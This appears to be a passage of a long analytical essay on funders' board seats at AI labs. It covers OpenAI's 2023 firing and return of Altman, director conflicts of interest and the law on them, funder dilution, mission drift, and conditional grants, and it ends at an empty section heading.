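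That weekend, the directors considered merging with Anthropic. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy with the idea. The other directors were much more supportive, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. Toner's own description was less enthusiastic, calling the idea of Dario Amodei as chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto, 2026). The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles on Anthropic's side.

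OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. That answer is defensible in principle, because a nonprofit director has a duty to the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, but thought these weren't among them. Her answer must have sounded alarming to employees whose jobs and shares depended on the company. Toner said soon afterwards that one of the company's lawyers had tried to intimidate her, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

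On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider, and publicly stood by its decision to fire Altman. Altman asked Murati by text that night whether things were going well or badly, and she said very badly. She hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft.

More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept that offer. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning. Lightcap estimated in a text that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. It's unclear whether Microsoft would have paid that, but the directors had only days to decide whether the threat was serious.

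Not everyone who signed was loyal to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for highly capable AI, believed that OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety. She told the jury that she had signed only because she was afraid of what would happen without him.

Altman returned as chief executive on Tuesday, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

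### Altman's account and the outside review

When asked at the trial whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so", DW reported. He defended the for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI's lawyers focused on the directors who had dismissed him. Under their questioning, Sutskever said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. The lawyers also asked where Toner and McCauley lived, how often they came to the office, and whether they were experts in AI safety.

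After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion in firing him, but that his conduct did not require it to do so. It also found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond to its concerns.

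These conclusions are less favorable to Altman than they may sound, because a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust, even if nothing obliges it to. The investigation also had critics. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and Taylor had reportedly raised their many connections himself. Zilis's greatest concern was that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened. But Sutskever had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

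### Why the dismissal didn't last

One explanation is that no board in this position could have won. The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. Altman could leave, nearly all the staff could follow him, and Microsoft could employ them. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". According to GeekWire, Nadella described the partnership at the trial as benefiting both sides. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, also treat the turmoil as a result of OpenAI's structure.

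The other explanation is that the directors made avoidable mistakes. They relied heavily on secondhand claims from Murati without making sure she would support them in public. They had no permanent successor ready and gave employees almost no reasons for the dismissal. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, still testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". If these mistakes are why the dismissal failed, a better-prepared board might have succeeded, and the case is weaker evidence on whether board seats work.

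Better preparation would have been risky, though, because interviewing half a dozen executives or warning Microsoft could easily have alerted Altman. Sutskever had kept the memo secret to prevent that. The directors had less excuse for their silence after the announcement, when secrecy no longer protected the plan. A few specific examples, such as the startup fund, might have won over people like Campbell, who had signed out of fear.

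But Sutskever's change of mind suggests that a better explanation would not have been enough. He had written the memo and knew the case against Altman as well as anyone. He withdrew his support because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", not because he had come to trust Altman. Employees who heard the same evidence could have reached the same conclusion. The directors' mistakes probably made their defeat faster and more complete, but the directors would have needed the support of either Microsoft or much of the staff to win.

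### How the directors did on the four tests

Toner and McCauley changed decisions about who ran OpenAI and who supervised it. They helped stop the donation to Hurd, Toner's objection helped keep D'Angelo on the board, and they cast two of the four votes against Altman. But none of the published testimony seems to show that either of them got OpenAI to delay, change or drop a model. Karnofsky may have done so, but there is no public evidence.

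The results of the information test are mixed. The directors did not learn about ChatGPT through OpenAI's normal reporting, and they learned of Altman's stake in the startup fund only because of a dinner conversation. But Sutskever probably would not have sent a 52-page memo to outsiders who had no power to act on it. The seats were valuable because worried executives could take their concerns to the directors. Karnofsky planned weekly visits, so he probably had more regular contact with staff than Toner did. Sutskever believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and didn't think she had attended every board meeting in person.

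The directors prevailed over Altman on small matters, but their decision to remove him as CEO lasted less than a week. Karnofsky left the board before Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the same year that OpenAI received it. None of the three had a right to name a successor, and the safety expert they had wanted to add never joined the board.

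## Conflicts of interest that end or weaken a seat

A safety funder usually wants a director who understands AI well enough to question managers. Most people who do have worked at a lab, advised one or invested in one, or are close to somebody who has. These ties can help a person get a seat, but they can also make it hard to keep. Karnofsky, Zilis, Muehlhauser and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, all left boards over ties like these. (Reid Hoffman is not the Hoffman who questioned the price of Open Philanthropy's seat.)

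The conflicts fall into three kinds, and a director can have more than one:

- A private conflict, where the director or someone close to them stands to gain or lose from the lab's decisions.
- A funder conflict, where the funder's other interests clash with the lab's. These might be policy work, other grantees or shares in a competitor.
- Reverse influence, where the lab affects the judgment of the people who decide whether to fund it.

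### When someone close to a director starts a rival lab

Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei when it announced the OpenAI grant in 2017. She later worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky has written that she holds equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. For part of his time on the board, he therefore helped supervise his wife's employer, and the couple probably stood to gain if it grew. He kept the seat despite this conflict and left in 2021, after she had helped found Anthropic.

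While his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI, Karnofsky had a reason to avoid falling out with its leaders or slowing the company down. Once she helped run Anthropic, he had a reason to want OpenAI slowed down, and much of what he heard at board meetings would have been useful to a competitor. The earlier conflict was arguably worse for a safety funder, because it could have made him less willing to object, without anyone noticing the change. Nothing public shows that either conflict affected his decisions.

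One commenter on the grant argued that losing the seat destroyed the deal's value, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought to keep it. But by 2021 Open Philanthropy had little leverage, since its published terms gave it no right to name a successor. It should have asked for that right in 2017, when it already knew that its director was about to marry into an OpenAI researcher's family.

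Zilis had a similar conflict. She worked at three of Musk's companies and sometimes passed him news about OpenAI after he left its board. Altman later invited her onto the board, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, so Musk got a friendly director even though he had no right to a seat.

Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, while she was a director, and the two agreed to keep his fatherhood secret. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet warned her that it was about to publish the story. Until then, most of her colleagues could not have judged the conflict because they did not know about it. The board discussed whether she should stay and decided that she could. Brockman testified that he had first learned of it from the media but trusted her to manage any conflict (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

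Zilis resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023, when Musk was starting xAI. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes a text in which she told a friend that the father of her babies was starting a competitor that would recruit from OpenAI, and so "there is nothing to be done". The board had accepted close family ties in both her case and Karnofsky's, and each seat ended only when the other person started a competing lab.

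Before she left, Zilis voted for the 2023 contract with Microsoft, which Musk later described as the point when the other founders "stole the charity". He sued over it, and in November 2024 he added Zilis as a plaintiff. If Musk had hoped that she would protect his interests as a donor, her vote went against them. But she owed her loyalty to OpenAI, and she may have thought the contract was good for it. When a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity".

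Zilis's closeness to Musk may also have hurt his case. OpenAI argued that he had known about its plans all along, and its lawyer William Savitt told reporters that she had passed him information. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, and he promised to appeal. We can't know how much her evidence mattered to the jurors, but a funder that gets information from a friendly insider may find it harder to argue later that it didn't know.

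### Hoffman left and D'Angelo stayed

Reid Hoffman had invested in OpenAI and advised it since 2015. Malay Mail (2023) reported that by March 2023 his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was building similar technology. He announced that he was leaving the board to avoid future problems. NECN quoted him wondering whether his seat might appear to lead to "differential economic advancement", which presumably meant better treatment for the companies he backed.

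Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account, based on unnamed sources. It reported that Altman insisted that Hoffman leave, and that Hoffman was unhappy about it and played down his role at Inflection.

The next month, Altman tried to remove D'Angelo over Quora's chatbot product, but the other directors resisted. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman that November, and the only one of them to stay on the board after Altman returned. Altman then wrote on X that D'Angelo had always been open about the conflict, had recused himself from decisions when appropriate, and had even offered to leave (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*). As far as outsiders know, D'Angelo's conflict was much the same in November as in April, so a chief executive can apparently treat the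 same conflict as a reason to remove a director or as proof of the director's good character.

Whatever Altman's motives were, the directors' rule about companies that trained their own frontier models could justify treating the two men differently, because Inflection was developing large language models and Quora wasn't. An agreed rule also protects a safety-minded director, because the chief executive can't invent a new standard for a director who is inconvenient.

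Semafor's reporter thought OpenAI would have been better off keeping Hoffman, who had long experience of management disputes and wouldn't have suffered much if Inflection had failed. If Hoffman and the two other directors who left in 2023 had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four who dismissed Altman would have needed a fifth vote. Hoffman's conflict of interest had nothing to do with Altman's honesty, but his departure made it easier for those four to act on their concerns about it.

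### Muehlhauser and Open Philanthropy's policy work

When Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024, the company said he wanted to focus on Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser himself said the seat conflicted with his work there and with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy.

At Anthropic he had to put the company's mission and interests first, while Open Philanthropy paid for work on how governments should regulate companies like it. A law requiring expensive tests before a model's release might protect the public at Anthropic's expense. It might also help Anthropic, if its smaller competitors couldn't afford the tests.

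Some observers didn't think this was a real conflict. One wrote that if Anthropic found it awkward for a director to support strong regulation, something was wrong with Anthropic. Another thought Open Philanthropy funded very little direct policy work, mostly on things Anthropic also supported, such as research on testing AI models. This observer considered the Anthropic seat the more important job, since Open Philanthropy could easily have found another policy officer with similar beliefs.

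The conflict remains even when the funder and the lab agree on policy. If a funder pays for advocacy that a lab welcomes while one of the funder's officers sits on the lab's board, lawmakers may reasonably suspect the funder of lobbying for the lab. Open Philanthropy would have found that suspicion hard to dispel because Moskovitz, its main donor, had also invested in Anthropic.

The point about replacing Muehlhauser is stronger, because Open Philanthropy could hire another policy officer but had no known right to appoint another Anthropic director. However, one reader inferred from press reports and Anthropic's charter that the Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take over Muehlhauser's seat in July 2024 anyway. If so, he gave up only a few months on the board, unless the trustees would have kept him on.

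### When the lab influences the funder

A lab's influence on its funder is harder to see, because nobody has to declare it or resign over it. Open Philanthropy chose to fund OpenAI partly on the advice of people who worked there, and those advisors would have been natural people to ask whether the grant was working.

Jobs can have a similar effect. People at a funder who think they might like to work at a lab someday have a reason not to annoy it, even if the lab does nothing to encourage this. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes leaving the funder after more than six years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He showed the post to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. One such move is not evidence of anything improper.

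Karnofsky's two roles also clashed over renewing the grant. As head of Open Philanthropy, he was supposed to ask whether it should stop funding OpenAI, but he had good reason, as an OpenAI director, to want another $30 million for the lab.

Foundations commonly deal with this by requiring employees to disclose seats on grantees' boards and stay out of decisions about those grantees' funding. This is easier for a foundation like Draper Richards Kaplan, which has many grantees and several people who can assess them, than for one whose executive director holds the seat. But a board member has less leverage once the lab knows that they have no say over its next grant. Draper Richards Kaplan's three-year limit may also reduce the conflict, since the employee leaves before becoming too attached to the grantee. Robin Hood avoids much of the problem by recommending board members from its donor network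 instead of its staff.

### The law on self-dealing and shared directors

Section 4941 of the Internal Revenue Code penalizes most deals between a private foundation and its insiders, even if the terms are fair. Insiders include the foundation's managers and large donors, their spouses, parents and children, and any company in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes. An insider who breaks the rule owes 10% of the amount involved for each year, and 200% if they don't undo the deal.

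This rule misses most of the conflicts described above. It doesn't count siblings as family. It also generally doesn't treat other charities as insiders for this purpose, so a foundation's grant to OpenAI's nonprofit would not be self-dealing just because the two shared a director. A donor who owned a few percent of a lab would be far below the 35% limit.

California has a separate rule, with some exceptions, for a nonprofit's transactions in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. Musk and Zilis tried to use it against OpenAI, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rejected the claim because neither was still a director or member. A director who resigns over a conflict of interest can therefore lose the right to sue over another director's conflict.

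Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, also bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, even if no harm results. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) sets out the main exceptions. At the time, the ban didn't apply if either company's competing sales were below about $4.9 million or less than 2% of its total sales. A director who was eligible when elected has a year to leave if the companies later become competitors. The statute doesn't limit the ban to companies listed on a stock exchange, although Meyer reported that it does.

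OpenAI's links to Microsoft twice raised the issue of conflicts of interest. Hoffman sat on both companies' boards until 2023. After Altman returned that November, Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, joined OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer. Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024. Musk alleged in his complaint that it did so after antitrust regulators began investigating, but the court later noted that he had produced no concrete evidence of the regulators' suspicion.

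The two agencies argued that an observer can sometimes count as a director, because otherwise companies could get around the ban by changing a job title. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge had "significant concerns" about Hoffman and Templeton. But she dismissed the claim a month later because both had left months before Musk raised it, so she never decided whether either arrangement was illegal.

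Karnofsky probably wouldn't have broken this law by staying, since he had no post at Anthropic. A funder that wants influence at several labs faces more risk. The agencies argued that an organization can itself violate the ban by sending agents to sit on boards for it, so a funder with employees on two competing labs' boards might be in violation. A written right to appoint directors offers no protection either. Under pressure from the Justice Department, the Chinese company Tencent withdrew two directors from the video game maker Epic Games in 2024 and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers on its own. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* warned companies to expect closer scrutiny of shared directors. Young labs with few sales can usually rely on the exceptions, so a funder is most likely to lose its seats under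 this law once the labs have become large and important.

### What each remedy costs

A director who discloses a conflict of interest loses almost no influence, but the conflict remains. If the disclosure comes early enough, colleagues can discount the director's advice or seek further advice.

Boards often combine disclosure with recusal. Douglas Chia, a governance expert at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that a conflicted director typically leaves the room for the discussion and doesn't vote. That can shift power to everyone else. On OpenAI's six-person board, the three outsiders could block a motion backed by the three founders. If one outsider left the room, the founders would have three of the five remaining votes and could pass it. (If that outsider stayed and abstained, the motion would still need four votes, assuming a majority of those present had to approve it.)

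Recusal may also achieve less than it seems to. Altman and Brockman disclosed their stakes in Helion and didn't vote on its proposed energy deal with OpenAI. But they still ran OpenAI, which was proposing the deal, and Zilis was uneasy about it.

A director can also sell the investment that causes the conflict. When someone asked Karnofsky whether his wife would sell all her Anthropic shares, he replied that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. A safety-minded shareholder who sells might remove a conflict but lose influence over a lab.

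Resigning ends most conflicts, but the funder loses the seat unless it can name a replacement. Nell Minow, a corporate governance specialist, thought technology directors with interests in competing AI companies should give up either the board seat or the competing interest, because AI affects "every aspect of operations and strategy" and they couldn't recuse themselves from all of it.

A funder can avoid the problem by choosing an outsider with no ties to the field, but such a person will probably understand less of what managers tell the board. Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough way to compare the two. Suppose a board with an AI expert learns the facts for itself 30% of the time, and one with an outsider 10%. Managers know the facts 90% of the time, and their preferred option is worth half as much to the board as its own. If the board's favorite option is worth 1, then each decision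 is worth on average:

- 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.615 with the expert taking part
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505 with the outsider
- 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the expert leaves the room and the board simply approves what managers propose

With these invented numbers, the expert is the better choice unless they have to stay out of more than two-thirds of decisions (0.11 / 0.165). D'Angelo, whose company was one of OpenAI's many customers, was probably well below that share. Karnofsky would probably have been above it after 2021, since almost anything OpenAI's board discussed could have helped a competitor.

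## How new money weakens a seat and shifts the mission

A safety funder's director can lose influence as the lab raises money from other people, even if the director has no conflicts of interest. The funder's contribution stays the same size while the total grows, so the lab has less reason to keep that funder happy. New investors may also make demands, and the lab may have to start earning revenue to attract them, either of which can change what the lab is trying to do.

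### Open Philanthropy's shrinking share

OpenAI (2024) put the cash donations to its nonprofit at $137 million in total. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 22% of that. This partly settles the old dispute over the price of the seat, since most of the $1 billion in pledges behind the 3% figure evidently never arrived as gifts. (OpenAI also received more than $100 million in computing credits. If those count, the share was at most 13%.)

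| Money counted | Running total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash gifts to the nonprofit | $137 million | 22% |
| Plus the for-profit's first round and Microsoft's $1 billion (2019) | $1.24 billion | 2.4% |
| Plus Microsoft's $10 billion (2023) | $11.2 billion | 0.27% |
| Plus SoftBank's $30 billion (2025) | $41.2 billion | 0.07% |

The totals leave out other funding rounds, so the later shares were really smaller still.

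A lab probably cares less about past gifts than about the next one. Brockman estimated in November 2017 that OpenAI could use at most $150 million the following year, according to notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Open Philanthropy was giving $10 million a year, enough for 24 days at that rate. At a lab that spends $10 billion a year, $10 million lasts about nine hours. If a lab risks only the donation by refusing a director's request for a month's delay, the possible loss gives the smaller lab a reason to consider the request, but not the larger one.

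A lab's goodwill toward a director hasn't exactly matched the funder's share of its money, though. Karnofsky stayed on the board for about two years after Microsoft's first investment and left for a different reason. Toner and McCauley kept their seats until 2023 with no known donation behind them. The funder's share probably matters most in a serious disagreement, when a lab's leaders have to consider what they would lose by removing a director.

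Even a funder who supplies most of the money may lose influence. In September 2017, Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said in November that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far. The others didn't accept his terms and privately considered removing him from the board. He left in February 2018. Although he was OpenAI's largest early donor, his share was also diluted, eventually to less than a third of the $137 million.

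### What a written right preserves

A designation right doesn't shrink in this way. A funder with a contractual right to name one of six directors can still do so when its share of the money has fallen to 0.07%. The other directors may dislike its choice, but they can't simply refuse to have a director named by the funder.

The right to a board seat can lose value if the board grows. Karnofsky had one vote in four in early 2018 and one in nine by 2021. A contract can protect against this, as Musk's proposals for a for-profit OpenAI would have. OpenAI (2024) published text messages describing a plan under which he would always get three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was greater. That would be 43% of a board of seven and 25% of a board of 12 or 16. In a September email, he instead asked for the first investors, mostly himself, to appoint four directors. Adding or removing most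 other directors would have needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so his four could have blocked these changes.

Musk expected this to rarely matter, because he thought a single vote almost never decided anything on a board of sensible people. But Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure gave him a path to absolute control of the technology, whatever he intended at the time. A safety funder who wants one reserved seat is asking for much less, but founders may similarly hesitate because they can't take the right back if the funder's views change.

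Written rights can also expire. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 venture capital investments in 119 companies. In 95% of the deals, the investors' special shares turned into ordinary ones under set conditions, almost always when the company sold shares to the public at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid. The investors then lost their special board rights.

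A safety funder that copied a standard venture contract would therefore lose its guaranteed director just as the company became large and successful. New investors may also want to renegotiate old terms. Kaplan and Stromberg found that about 30% of later funding rounds changed terms from an earlier one, most often the conversion price or the investors' claims if the company was sold or wound up. They don't list board seats among the terms that usually changed, so seats may be renegotiated less often.

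### How investors come to control boards

In the same contracts, venture capitalists held a majority of board seats in 12% of first rounds, 27% of second rounds and 55% of fourth or later rounds. The sample came from 14 venture capital firms that had a relationship with the researchers, so it may not be typical.

*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) followed 7,780 American start-ups from 2002 to 2017 and found much the same pattern. Founders and executives controlled 47% of boards at the first financing, but by the fourth, investors controlled 62%. In between, neither side had a majority on many boards, and independent directors could break ties. The typical board after the second round had two executives, two investors and one independent director.

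That is a good position for a safety-minded independent director, but it may not last. Suppose the executives vote as one bloc and the investors as another. On the board of five, the independent director decides the result whenever the blocs disagree, which is two of the four ways they can vote. If a third investor joins, a motion needs four votes, and the independent director is decisive only when the investors are in favor and the executives are against. With a fourth investor on a board of seven, the investors can pass anything themselves and the independent director is never decisive, even though nobody has removed the director or broken a promise.

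Investors gain seats partly because they own more of the company after each round, but Ewens and Malenko found that investors still gained seats after accounting for ownership. How badly the company needs money also seems to matter. Ewens and Malenko tested this using Amazon's launch of cloud computing in 2006, which let some start-ups rent computers instead of buying them. The chance of investor control at the first financing fell by about a quarter in the industries that benefited most, compared with other industries.

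Investors' bargaining power depends on how much money a company needs and how many investors are competing to provide it. As venture money became more plentiful, the share of start-ups under investor control after the second round fell from 60% for those first financed in 2003 to about 25% for those first financed in 2013. Frontier AI has become far more expensive, which would tend to strengthen investors, but they have also been very keen to fund the leading labs. That may be why OpenAI could raise billions without giving them a board majority. Its investors have mostly had influence in other ways, such as Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

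### What makes a mission drift

Mission drift occurs when an organization's activity gradually moves away from its stated purpose, usually toward what brings in money. People usually attribute it to one of four causes, and OpenAI's history has an example of each.

Organizations that depend on revenue start to favor work that customers will pay for. OpenAI says it had to show investors by 2020 that its technology could earn money, so it built its first product. It also says it learned from the product how much safety in the real world differs from what it had expected in the lab, so the product may have helped the mission in some ways.

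Investors can demand changes as a condition of investing. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that investors wanted to back it but, for the amount of money it needed, required ordinary shares and a less unusual structure.

Managers and staff may also have money at stake. In September 2017, before the for-profit company existed, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and was why they hadn't pushed harder on who would control the company. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that staff had been about to sell shares when Altman was dismissed in 2023, and that some had millions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's lawyers said there was no support for the claim that money was the staff's only motive. The former employee called the lawyers' statement a lie, and said many who signed the letter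 backing Altman didn't really trust him but thought the company would otherwise die.

A funder can also pull an organization toward the funder's own interests. According to OpenAI, Musk, a donor who sat on the charity's board, asked it in early 2017 to send a team to improve the self-driving software at Tesla, his car company. Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla. Later he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to make him look bad.

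A safety funder could cause mission drift too, even with better motives. Open Philanthropy welcomed OpenAI's retreat from its early promise to distribute AI widely, but someone who had donated because of that promise could reasonably have called it drift. Whether a director is protecting or changing the mission depends partly on which version of the mission one starts from.

### How researchers measure drift in microfinance

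Most attempts to measure mission drift come from microfinance. Armendáriz and Szafarz begin with what lenders say their mission is. If it is reducing poverty, average loan size is a convenient measure, because a lender whose average loan keeps growing may be moving to richer customers.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, applied this test to 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. They also checked whether lenders had moved from rural to urban customers, from group loans to individual ones, and away from women. The average loan didn't grow, even though income per person in developing countries almost doubled over the period. Group and rural lending became more common. Only the measure for women got worse. Overall, they found no sign that the industry was drifting.

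They did find that loans were larger at lenders with higher profits or higher costs per client. Leaving out deposits and risk, their model of a lender comes down to

average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) / margin,

where the margin is the difference between the interest rate the lender charges and the rate it pays for money. Suppose the margin is 25%, each client costs $80 a year to serve and the lender wants a profit of $20 per client. The average loan then has to be $400. If the lender wants $40 instead, it has to be $480, and the poorest customers may no longer qualify. But if the lender also cuts its costs to $60, it can make the higher profit on the original $400.

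In the data, costs mattered more than profits, so a lender can drift from its mission without seeking higher profits, because its work is expensive. This seems relevant to AI labs, whose costs have risen greatly. A small lender can try to spend less per client, but a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep up with its competitors' spending.

Loan size is a rough measure of mission drift. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* notes that lenders keep first loans small to limit their risk and lend more once a client has repaid. Loans can therefore grow while the customers stay the same. An industry-wide average can also hide lenders that did drift. Lenders that converted from charities into companies are the closest comparison with OpenAI, and the evidence on them is mixed. Mersland and Strøm cite earlier work on 39 converted lenders that kept to their mission,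 but a much larger dataset shows bigger loans and a smaller share of women borrowers after conversion.

AI safety has no equivalent of loan size. Possible measures include the share of computing power that a lab uses for safety research and how long it tests models before release. Labs don't publish either consistently, and longer testing isn't necessarily better. For OpenAI, outsiders mostly have to rely on its legal documents and stated goals to judge whether its mission has drifted.

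### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI aimed at first to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2017, its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computers. They first tried to raise more as a nonprofit, and in February 2018 OpenAI announced several new donors and a larger contribution from Reid Hoffman. The list included Tallinn, who reportedly gave nothing in the end. A few weeks before the announcement, Brockman had told Musk that the people he was talking to were somewhat interested in donating and very interested in investing.

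In 2019, OpenAI therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Altman later wrote that the board could cancel everyone's equity if safety required it.

On paper, this was a fairly strong defense against drift. OpenAI also reworded its mission. The new mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity, and it no longer mentioned being free from the need for financial returns. OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal.

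The cap on investor returns didn't limit how much the company depended on its investors, as the board found when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

### The conversion of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. One of OpenAI's reasons was that the existing structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, though many people would have said the structure was meant to prevent that.

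This plan shows that new money can also weaken a seat by moving control of the lab to another board. Even a funder with an unbreakable right to name a director of the nonprofit would have had its director overseeing grants to hospitals and schools while the other board made the decisions about AI. To prevent this, a designation right would have to follow control of the lab from one legal entity to the next.

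OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025, after widespread criticism, and completed a revised conversion that October. The nonprofit still controls the company and the mission statement is the same, but the company's directors now have to balance the mission against investors' interests in most decisions. Safety and security decisions are an exception under OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general.

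The conversion also removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, in exchange for its old claim, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* put Microsoft's share at nearly 27%.

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total (an invented figure). If the company produced $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the caps and would receive $312 billion from its 26% stake. If the company produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps and would receive $2.6 trillion now. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion ($1 trillion / 0.74).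 The nonprofit would also receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap.

For a safety funder, the effect on investors' incentives may matter more. Investors who have reached their cap gain nothing if another gamble by the company succeeds, but without a cap they have a reason to want the company to take it.

### Whether the mission needed the money

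OpenAI answers its critics by saying that donations could never have paid for its mission. In 2019 it estimated that building artificial general intelligence would cost about $10 billion, 73 times what it had raised in cash donations. When the 2025 conversion closed, board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the change would let OpenAI keep pushing the frontier of AI.

Musk's messages support the first part of this. By Brockman's account, Musk said in 2017 that donors would run away when they saw the $10 billion figure. In December 2018 he told OpenAI that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that it needed billions every year. He now says the founders betrayed a charity, but at the time he seems to have agreed that donations couldn't fund OpenAI.

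This doesn't show that OpenAI had to build the most advanced AI itself to fulfill its mission. A safety funder might have preferred a smaller lab that studied risks and advised others. But Open Philanthropy wanted to influence a lab at the frontier, and a lab that ran only on donations would probably have fallen behind. The growth it needed from OpenAI was therefore also going to make its own money unimportant.

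The need for capital explains OpenAI's 2019 restructuring better than its 2025 one. OpenAI raised more than $11 billion from Microsoft alone with the profit cap and the mission-first duty in place. Its lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its governance. However, Obsolete noted that Bloomberg had reported more investor demand than OpenAI could accept in its October 2024 round. Both accounts could be true, since some investors may have stayed away while others competed for shares.

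SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, gave the clearest indication of what the old structure cost OpenAI. It agreed to invest $30 billion but could reduce that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not convert, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. SoftBank didn't need a board seat to press for the conversion, because part of its money depended on it. OpenAI would still have had $20 billion if it kept the old structure, but $10 billion is a lot to give up when competitors are spending so quickly, and other investors may have had stricter terms. When OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective.

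## Conditional and restricted grants

SoftBank did not need a board seat to press OpenAI to convert. It made $10 billion of its investment depend on the conversion. Donors can use the same method. A conditional grant is one that the funder pays, continues or lets the recipient keep only if stated events happen. A restricted grant is one that the recipient may spend only on a stated purpose. A grant can be both conditional and restricted.

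### How the terms work

Grant agreements commonly use four kinds of term:

- Installments: the funder pays in parts, each after the recipient reaches a milestone.
- Purpose restrictions: the recipient may spend the money only on certain work.
- Matching terms: the funder pays a dollar for each dollar the recipient raises or spends on the same work.
- Return clauses: a recipient that breaks the terms must repay the money or pass it to another charity.

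A funder can enforce installment and matching terms by withholding money. Purpose restrictions and return clauses tend to be weaker than they look, because the recipient already has the money and the funder may have to go to court to enforce them. Return clauses often send the money to another charity instead of the donor, partly because a donor can lose the tax deduction on a gift that may come back. This also gives the other charity a reason to watch for a breach.

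The published terms of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI didn't make any payment depend on what OpenAI did.

### A $30 million grant in three parts

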